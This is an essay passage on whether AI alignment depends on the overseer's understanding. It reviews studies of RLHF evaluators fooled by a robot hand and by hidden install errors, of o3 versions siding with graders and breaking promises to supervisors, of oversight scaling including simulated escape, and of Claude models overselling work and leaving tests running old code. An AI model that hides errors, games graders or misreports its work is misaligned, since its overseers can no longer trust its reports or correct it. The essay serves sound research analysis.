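"Expertise" in these studies nearly always means knowledge of medicine, programming or data science. A person can have that knowledge without knowing how a particular AI system behaves, and vice versa. The players who learned that Marvin failed on small circles learned when to overrule it, though they knew nothing about how to spot a defective object. The physicians knew a great deal about skin disease but had no experience of CORA's tendency to support a wrong answer with a relevant-looking passage.

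Take the two people who asked GPT-4o about a headache. A neurologist in their place would have mentioned the sudden onset and rejected the advice to lie down in a dark room. Someone who used GPT-4o every day but knew no medicine might have known that its advice can change with the wording, and rephrased the question. If the answers conflicted, that would have been a useful warning, but that person still couldn't have told which to believe.

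Knowledge of a subject may even mislead people about a system. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that experts judge accurately within their own fields because long practice has taught them to recognise familiar patterns. A physician has learned those patterns from patients and colleagues. Physicians have good reason to defer to a colleague who cites a guideline, because the colleague has usually read it and believes it settles the question, but the habit of deferring to a cited guideline is less reliable with CORA.

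Experts also misjudge how much an AI is helping them. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues (cited by Ma and colleagues), experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them about 20% slower. The tools dated from early 2025, and today's might well save them time, but the developers misjudged their own work in a field they knew well. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists checking an AI system that grades teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its output and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct judgments.

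Using AI a lot doesn't seem to make up for a lack of expertise. In the experiment with hidden defects in billing and other programs, Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects people fixed, although skill in Python did. Feedback about the particular agent may have been more useful. After three of the six tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. Everybody received the feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

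Any lesson may also have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had done one faultless task in between. These are too few cases to establish how fast vigilance fades, but they suggest that people who know an agent makes mistakes can still stop looking for them after it gets something right.

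### Does failing to help someone count as misalignment?

These results support a broad form of the causal thesis, since the same model can lead to good outcomes with one person and bad outcomes with another. The original, narrower thesis concerned an overseer's ability to model the system, but most of these studies measured knowledge of the subject. Researchers also can't randomly assign people to be experts, so part of the difference may come from other things, such as how carefully experts tend to work. The improvement after feedback is the closest these studies come to measuring the effect of knowing the system itself.

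The constitutive thesis follows from this only if we add the premise that a system is misaligned with a person to the extent that it fails to help them. Anyone who uses "aligned" to mean "reliably does what people want" will accept this premise by definition and conclude that GPT-4o was misaligned with most of the people who asked it about their symptoms. The premise is false under Christiano's definition, because an assistant can try to help and fail.

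The premise also has consequences that even defenders of the relational accounts might want to avoid. The control group chose the wrong level of care more than half the time, mostly after consulting search engines and health websites, but it would be strange to call those websites misaligned with them. One participant in the trial deliberately withheld symptoms to test the model's suggestions later. If the model then failed to help, the participant would have made it misaligned by keeping quiet. A physician who rejected one of CORA's wrong answers and accepted the next would have had an aligned system for one question and a misaligned one a few minutes later. The constitutive thesis is supposed to be about a lasting ability of the overseer, and a single success or failure doesn't establish that ability.

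A defender could restrict the premise to failures the system should have prevented. People can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask. If someone tells GPT-4o about a stomach ache and it lists conditions without asking where the pain is, it has arguably failed that person in a way a search engine has not. The narrower premise excludes the participant who withheld symptoms on purpose, and it fits the transcripts much better.

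But as with the missing refunds, whether the missing question is a sign of misalignment depends on why the model left it out. The model may not have recognised that the location of the pain mattered. Or its training may have taught it to aim for replies that people like at first sight, and people tend to prefer a quick, confident list to a series of questions. We can't tell which from the transcripts. If the second explanation is right, the model has the wrong aim with everyone who uses it, including a doctor who gets a good answer by describing the pain fully in the first message and so never discovers the problem.

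## How do an evaluator's beliefs shape what a system learns?

A chatbot that answers too soon may have learned to do so from the evaluators whose judgments shaped it during RLHF. Those evaluators and the unfinished model are also a human-AI pair, and if the evaluators keep making the same mistake, the model can learn a habit that it repeats with every later user.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early example. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to a goal. This worked well when they could see what was going on. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. But a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers added thick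 white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Evaluators can reward only what they believe happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a system learns as a result. Their evaluator sees records of two courses of events, A and B, and prefers A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where V is the value the evaluator believes each one produced, and β measures how consistently they choose the one they think is better. If β is 1 and the evaluator prefers A 73% of the time, A must seem about one point better to them. With enough comparisons, RLHF can recover all of these differences. It then treats them as differences in real value, although they are differences in apparent value. The system therefore learns the policy with the highest J_obs, the average value it seems to produce, which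 may not be the policy with the highest J, the average value it does produce.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. Working drivers earn 1 point, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt loses 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, but the evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses a further r points. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers or failed and hid the error. The evaluator's suspicion, s, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

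A silent log then seems worth 1 − s(5 + r), while a visible error is worth −4. Hiding errors looks better than showing them when s is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the assistant learns to hide errors from any evaluator whose suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%. A harsher penalty lowers the threshold, but the evaluator can apply it only in proportion to their suspicion.

The table gives the average values for two cases with r = 1. In the first, the CUDA installation works 50% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. In the second, it works 10% of the time and the suspicion is 90%.

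| | True value (works 50%) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (works 10%) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In simulations of both cases, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant learned whichever behavior looked most valuable to the evaluator. With the moderately suspicious evaluator, it hid its errors. With the very suspicious one, it attempted an installation that would probably fail, because stopping would have looked like a cover-up. No level of suspicion would have taught it to stop when the chance of success was 10%. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it earns credit if the installation succeeds and leaves the same error-free log as stopping if it fails.

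### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

These two mistakes have names. For any course of events, the evaluator's overestimation is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation is the reverse. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is really best:

- Deceptive inflation: the selected policy increases the evaluator's average overestimation and looks better to them.
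- Overjustification: the selected policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimation but is really worse.

A more accurate evaluator can be part of a failure. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their supervisor for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the supervisor better informed but the student worse off.

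They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and wouldn't select the policy that is, at least one of the two failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The selected policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

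A single policy can show both. In another example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, it logs only errors, so an empty log can mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the assistant never tried. Suppose that Python is worth 1 point, and NumPy adds 5 but installs correctly only half the time. A failed installation loses 1 point, and so does a long log that proves success, because the evaluator would prefer not to read it. The best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, which is worth 3 points on average, but the evaluator won't teach the assistant to do this. An evaluator who thinks an empty log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success teaches it to skip NumPy and still get credit for it, while a more sceptical evaluator teaches it to install NumPy and produce the long log.

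These evaluators lack an accurate mental model of the assistant. If an evaluator knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about probabilities, apparent and true value would be equal on average, even if the evaluator saw no log. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and the evaluator would also have to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training.

Two evaluators with different suspicions can therefore train the same starting model into assistants that behave differently. This is good evidence for a version of the causal thesis in which the overseer's understanding matters during training, but it gives less support to the constitutive thesis. Once the assistant has learned to suppress errors, it will do so for a senior engineer as well as for a beginner, so a defender of the model-level account can say that the evaluator's mistake caused a flaw that now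 belongs to the model.

### Giving credit to the right event

The person who approved of the robot hand believed it was holding the object. Their approval was good evidence that they valued holding the object, but training credited that approval to the hand's actual position. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose instead crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed the system was doing.

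They assume that people value events for their features, such as whether a program works. If w_i is the weight an evaluator gives to feature i, then

true value = Σ w_i × (actual strength of feature i)

feedback = Σ w_i × (strength the evaluator believes feature i has)

The weights are the same in both sums, so developers who know what the evaluator believed about each example can try to work out the weights from the feedback, then use them to calculate true values.

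Suppose only two features matter: whether a program works, which the evaluator values at +2, and whether it has a security hole, which they value at −5. The developers don't know these weights. The evaluator might see any of these programs:

| Program | Actual features | Believed features | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, no hole | Works, no hole | +2 |
| B | Works, hole | Works, no hole | +2 |
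| C | Works, no hole | Works, hole | −3 |

If the evaluator sees only A and B, ordinary training will give security holes a weight of zero, because B has one and scores as well as A. Developers who know that the evaluator missed the hole can avoid this mistake, but they learn only that working code is worth 2. The weight of a hole could still be anything, including a large positive number. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. In general, developers cannot rule out any change to the weights that would leave all the feedback the same, and the ambiguity consists of the differences such changes would make to true values.

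With A and C instead, the developers can subtract one score from the other and find that a hole is worth −3 − 2 = −5. They can then value B correctly at −3, although the evaluator would give it +2. The evaluator was wrong about C, but the feedback was still useful because their beliefs about the two programs differed in the feature the developers needed to learn about. The ambiguity disappears if the developers can build every combination of features that can really occur by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the evaluator believes the programs have.

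Prior knowledge can also make up for missing feedback. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, developers want to know how much a child called Alice cares about four features of stories. They would normally need her opinion of at least four stories, but three are enough if the developers already know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

Developers will rarely know exactly which features an evaluator thinks in, so Lang and Forré also ask when an imperfect belief model is good enough. One belief model covers a second if, for any weights in the second, some weights in the first give the same true values and the same feedback. Suppose the developers distinguish holes in the login page from holes elsewhere, while the evaluator thinks only of "holes". The developers can give both kinds of hole the same weight, so their model covers the evaluator's as long as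 it also reproduces which holes the evaluator notices. A model whose only feature was "works" would not cover the evaluator's, because it would have to value A and B equally.

The covering model with two kinds of hole has three unknown weights, so programs A and C are no longer enough to determine them. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. But if it leaves none, it gives the right values even though the evaluator doesn't use its concepts.

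This has had little testing. Lang and colleagues simulated a simpler correction, in which the training process is given the probability that the evaluator assigns to each explanation of a log. Ordinary RLHF had failed to produce the best policy in four cases, and the correction produced it in three of them. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the feedback could not fully determine the value of hiding failures.

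For more realistic tasks, Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build covering models from the internal features of large language models. To correct the score of program B, such a model would have to detect a hole that the evaluator missed and also predict that the evaluator would miss it. This would be difficult when the correction is needed because the evaluator knows less than the system.

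### When the system has the wrong idea of the person

Correcting for a person's beliefs requires a model of the person, and that model may be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies a robot that learns what someone wants by watching them. A literal person does what they want, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot what they want. A literal robot assumes it is watching a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic one.

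In their example, the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot that began with even odds will think there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, while a pedagogic robot will be certain that it is forbidden.

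Suppose the robot can now guess the rule or ask about it. A correct guess earns both parties 4 points, a wrong guess costs both 8, and asking earns both 2, because it always gives the right answer but takes time. A literal robot that sees someone on the pavement will ask, and a pedagogic robot will guess. If the grass is as likely to be allowed as not, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
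|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 2.5 | 1 |
| Pedagogic person | 3 | 4 |

The best pair is a good teacher and a robot that expects one. But a robot that is wrong about the person does much better if its mistake is to be too literal, because it then wastes some time asking questions. If it instead assumes that a literal person is teaching, it infers a message from a choice that wasn't meant to convey one.

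Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in every common-payoff game, meaning any game in which the person and the robot always receive the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. The proof needs three comparisons:

1. U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
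3. U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

Therefore U(P, L) ≥ U(L, P), which means a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

The literal robot did even better with real people than the proof suggests. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the conditions, participants were told that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot inferred from these demonstrations which colours were safe at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, even when people were trying to teach.

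One reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it as the theory expects. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who tried to teach. In simulations, this mixture of people reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. The mixture explains only part of the result, and Milli and Dragan think people also departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

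Giving the robot a more accurate model of people won't necessarily solve the problem, because a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse for working out what they want. Some actions make sense only with one goal. A robot that sees such an action will infer the right goal, even if it badly misjudged how often people would take that action. Inference therefore depends on how well the model handles actions that fit several goals, and a model can get better at predicting the first kind of action while getting worse on the second.

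Carey and Everitt's instruction-following system avoided this risk, but Lang and Forré's method depends on a theory of how the evaluator thinks. In Lang and colleagues' version, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when no ambiguity remains. But the people in the tile experiment may have differed from the pedagogic model by more than a small amount.

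### Siding with the grader

A capable model may also form beliefs about what is scoring it, which in much of today's training is an automated grader, such as a program that tests code. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the model under test on different sets. One set might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, while the other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only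 what each party preferred, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The conflict between the parties is essential. A model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may assume that users like them too, and adopt them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure

gap = R(grader prefers f, users oppose f) − R(grader opposes f, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature f. If a model used double quotation marks 80% of the time in the first condition and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. (The main results express the gap in log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable.) As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party,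 though it often failed to for the model trained to please users.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users or with OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

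One test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. It could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

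The left-hand column shows how much the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. An evaluator who rewarded honesty and looked only at the right-hand column would miss this and conclude that further training had made the model more trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs. But they also found a large effect in a different model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained this model on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the one that cheated. Training may favour learning to predict the grader because this strategy works on almost any task. *Physics of RL*, which uses a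 simple mathematical model of training, suggests that more varied tasks therefore make the strategy more likely to emerge.

### Aligned with the evaluator, or with nobody?

Under Christiano's definition, the late version of o3 can't be aligned with its grader, because a program that runs tests doesn't want anything. The developers who chose the grader do want things, and a model would normally have good reason to treat the grader's scores as evidence of what they want. In this experiment, the documents contradicted that evidence. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise so that the tests would pass.

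A human evaluator is a harder case, because a person does want something. The people who judged the robot hand wanted it to hold the object, and they approved when they thought it did. A system that aimed only at their approval would need only to look as if it were holding the object. The evaluators would withdraw their approval if they could see the scene from the side, so the system would not be trying to do what they want, even if they rated it highly.

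If the evaluators could see everything that mattered to them, a system that sought their approval would have to hold the object to get it, and would behave like an intent-aligned system. A defender of a relational account could call the system aligned with these evaluators and misaligned with less observant ones. This describes the outcomes well, but it implies that a careless evaluator could make the system misaligned just by replacing an observant one. Højmark and colleagues reject this usage, holding that a model that knowingly pleases its grader against its developers' wishes should not count as aligned. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise treats motives centred on scoring well as a form of misalignment.

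Such a system may not even be aligned with its evaluator. OpenAI points out that a model may detect that it is in a safety test and wrongly infer that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. If it obeyed them, it would satisfy neither its evaluator nor its developers.

A system can also fool its evaluators without seeking their approval. The robot hand of 2017 learned that a certain position was rewarded, almost certainly without any awareness that people were watching. Lang and colleagues' theorem likewise covers how a policy affects the evaluator's beliefs and leaves open what the system is aiming at, so their assistant might suppress error messages only because training reinforced doing so.

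The method of contrasting beliefs could help tell these cases apart. If a robot came to believe that its evaluators had installed a second camera at the side, it would start holding the object at once if it was seeking their approval. A robot that had only learned a position would stay where it was until further training changed the habit. Neither robot is trying to do what the evaluators want, but they need different remedies. Training with a better view should correct the habit, but it might teach the approval-seeking robot only that this particular trick no longer works.

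## Can a person oversee a system that knows more than they do?

A second camera would have shown people whether the robot hand was holding the object, but a better view may not help an overseer who can't follow a system's reasons for what it does. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes this difficulty as a lack of ground truth, which is a reliable way to find out whether an output was good. If a person can read a record of what a system did and recognise what was wrong, developers can fix the fault and try again, but if the system is smarter than the person, the fault may be too subtle for them to notice. Researchers call methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable system "scalable oversight".

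On the constitutive thesis, being aligned partly consists in having an overseer who can model the system, so a system that nobody can model is aligned with nobody, however well it treats people. Critics can take this as a refutation, because a system whose only goal was to help, and which cured diseases by methods no one could follow, would count as unaligned, as would one secretly working against its users. Defenders can accept the result. If nobody can direct, check or correct the system, people are depending on luck, and they may not want to call that alignment.

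Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores a very large gap in understanding by imagining humans who serve ants. In one version, the humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that the ants recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal drug because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters to kill. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that could grasp the options would be a very different creature.

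The ants in the first version resemble the vigilant novice, who stays safe by stopping every task and so gets nothing from the system. Conitzer grants that the real gap may be smaller. An AI might understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions, with effort and help. He sees little reason to be confident of this, but suspects that many alignment researchers implicitly assume a gap of about this size.

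### Comparing what two parties know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gives a preliminary definition of what an overseer would need to know to keep up with a more capable system. He calls this property ascription universality. The overseer, A, can be anything that answers questions, such as a team of people or a person judging a debate between AIs. To have this property, A must be better informed than a computation C, which could be a language model together with the process that trained it.

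To find out what A believes, we ask it. C may not answer questions, or may not answer honestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it:

- Take whatever answers it gives as its beliefs.
- Assume that it is trying to achieve something, and infer the beliefs that would make sense of its choices. A chess program's moves might imply that it expects Black to win from a certain position.
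- Ask how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a number, and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime.

These methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same computation, and A has to compete with all of those beliefs. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition.

He then needs a way to compare A's beliefs with C's. It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. A doctor who learns that a patient smokes will rightly raise her estimate of the chance that he has lung disease, which takes her further from the truth if he happens to be healthy. Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from a third perspective, that of someone deciding which to trust. Write E₁ for A's expectations,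 E₂ for C's, and E for the judge's. Then E₁ dominates E₂ from the judge's perspective if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The left side is what the judge expects X to be after learning something about both sets of beliefs. The right side is what the judge then expects A's estimate of X to be. If the two are always equal, the judge adopts A's estimate no matter what they learn about C's.

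Suppose X is 1 if a program contains a hidden flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and that A puts the chance of a flaw at 30% while C puts it at 2%. If a judge hears both figures and settles on 30%, the judge thinks A has already accounted for anything useful C knows. If the judge settles on 20% instead, the judge thinks C knows something A has missed, so A doesn't dominate C.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets A's resources grow with C's, for example by making a debate longer. A is ascription universal if it dominates every C when given these extra resources. If C devised a plan to trick such an A, the judge would not expect the plan to succeed. Christiano concedes that this is weaker than knowing the plan will fail.

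### Whose perspective counts?

Universality depends heavily on the judge. If the judge knows a fact that A doesn't, the judge will sometimes correct A's estimates, and the equation fails. A debate judged by Christiano may therefore be universal from his perspective, but a debate judged by Alice can't be unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. One comment on the essay gives the extreme example of a random number that the judge has just thought of. Nobody else could know the number, so no overseer would count as universal to that judge.

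In Christiano's other case, Google's engineers conclude that an AI they built serves its users' interests reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree, as with any product. The engineers could make the AI defer to users' beliefs when those beliefs differ from the engineers' own, but Christiano notes that such evaluations have to "bottom out somewhere".

The definition thus involves three parties: the system, its overseer, and whoever decides whether the overseer knows enough. The engineers and the user could disagree about the same overseer and system without either being confused. This is closer to the evidential thesis than to the constitutive one, because the engineers and the user differ in their grounds for trust.

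Christiano was not very worried about the engineers. He was more worried about designs that limit what each human overseer can see, though he thought such limits may be necessary because very complicated inputs could lead a person to behave badly. People who see only short messages can't use everything they know. An overseer made up of such people would fail the test if judged by anyone with their full knowledge, so researchers would have to judge it from a less informed perspective and then decide whether that perspective was good enough. But that decision could require the very judgement that the definition was supposed to provide.

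A reply in the discussion under the essay gives an example. Suppose somebody proves that you would expect an AI to do good if you didn't know much chemistry. You should probably be pleased, but the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist could foresee. The reply calls this a sign that the definition is deficient. Christiano hoped that a better definition would refer to justified belief instead of a particular person's beliefs, so that whether an overseer knew enough wouldn't depend on who was asking. He didn't know how to write one, and said that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

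### Recognising a good answer

A judge may also trust the wrong overseer. Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), argues that it takes some expertise to recognise expertise. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

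Wentworth is criticising plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, but his argument applies to any work that clients couldn't do themselves. Ignorant clients may misunderstand what an expert tells them. They may also hire a fraud, because it takes some taste in design to tell a good designer from a bad one. Similarly, evaluators who can't tell expert work from confident nonsense can't train an AI to produce only expert work. And if clients don't notice that anything has gone wrong, they have no reason to try again.

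In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model produces whatever text would likely follow that question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss trusts the answer because nobody has realised that it isn't a forecast. A better interface might prevent this mistake, but its designer would have to know about the mistake first. Wentworth advises clients to learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

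But checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check them is quick. A review below Wentworth's essay treats this as the main hope for delegating such work. The reviewer argues that if people couldn't recognise good ideas they hadn't thought of themselves, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anybody. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that discusses the same sketch, compares the client to a consumer. It argues that people who couldn't build a product can often tell when it doesn't work, and that the client should have talked about what the lines were for.

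However, consumers can judge only the effects they notice. Using a billing program for a week shows only that it handled that week's bills, whereas multiplying the factors fully checks a factorisation. People can also recognise a flaw that someone points out without being able to confirm that there are no others.

Debate uses this difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI that writes long legal contracts. Another copy of the AI picks out suspicious lines, so the human judge only has to decide whether those lines are a problem. The aim is feedback as good as the human would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect for as long as they liked. This standard refers to a hypothetical overseer, so a relational account that adopted it would no longer make alignment depend on the abilities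 of actual people.

Debate seems to help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that gain could easily be due to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser than with two who argued for opposite answers. The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and human advisers often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. Most chatbot users also have only one adviser, though it presumably argues for wrong answers less often.

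### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. They had language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. The four main games were a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, a search for flaws planted in code, and a simulation of an AI trying to escape from its developer.

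Each model received a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If O is the overseer's rating and S is the system's, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a system 400 points ahead leaves it with about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They propose that skill at a game has two plateaus. Below a certain level of general ability, a player can't play at all, and slightly more ability makes no difference. Skill then rises steadily until the player has mastered the game, after which more ability again adds nothing. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. In a simple counting game, the models' ratings roughly followed this pattern.

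The upper plateau offers some hope for human overseers. A person who has mastered noughts and crosses will not lose at it, even to a system that knows more about everything else. Someone could therefore oversee a much more capable system on any task simple enough for them to master.

For harder tasks, developers could try nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer is rated 400 points higher than a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either rating. Suppose also that the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability. With a single step, the two ratings are equal and the chance of success is 50%. With two steps of 200 points, each step has a 76% chance of success, and the chance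 that both succeed is 58%. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to 56%, because the risk of failure from the added step outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the ratings they had measured. The table gives the estimated success of nested oversight, with the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

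| Game | Estimated success | Success by acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Close to 0% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% | Close to 0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Close to 0% |

Debate's large apparent advantage in safety is misleading, because a judge could do almost as well by tossing a coin. The estimates generally fall further as the gap between overseer and system widens. They assume that the measured trends continue without reaching a plateau. Language models from 2025 or earlier played all the overseers, so the estimates don't show how well people would do.

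In every game except the search for hidden flaws, greater general ability raised overseers' ratings more than those of the systems they faced. The chance of successful oversight therefore depends on the task as well as the two players, which fits the causal thesis. The results have no bearing on the constitutive thesis, because the researchers instructed every system to defeat its overseer.

### Work that is hard to check

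A system can mislead its overseer without being told to, even if it isn't beyond human understanding. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that two Anthropic models he worked with, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check.

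In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several jobs at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and presented this as a way to preserve compatibility. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In another case, a model built a set of questions that gave away part of the reasoning they were supposed to test. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

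Asking about issues takes no special knowledge, so this example gives some support to the view that checking is easier than doing. But the user has to think to ask, and a neat sample gives a novice little reason to do so.

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded these models for appearing to succeed, and doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work. A reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, accepts his account of the behaviour but describes it as more like a reflex than the pursuit of a reward, since it persists with users who plainly dislike it. Greenblatt's evidence also comes from his own experience, with models that newer ones have replaced and on tasks harder than most people's. He thought it about 70% likely that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where experts disagree and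 checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much safety research consists of such tasks, for example deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the next. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the work of showing that each new generation of AI is safe, and assume that none of the agents is secretly working against it. Even then, training on human approval would tend to leave the errors that people don't notice. The agents might also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them.

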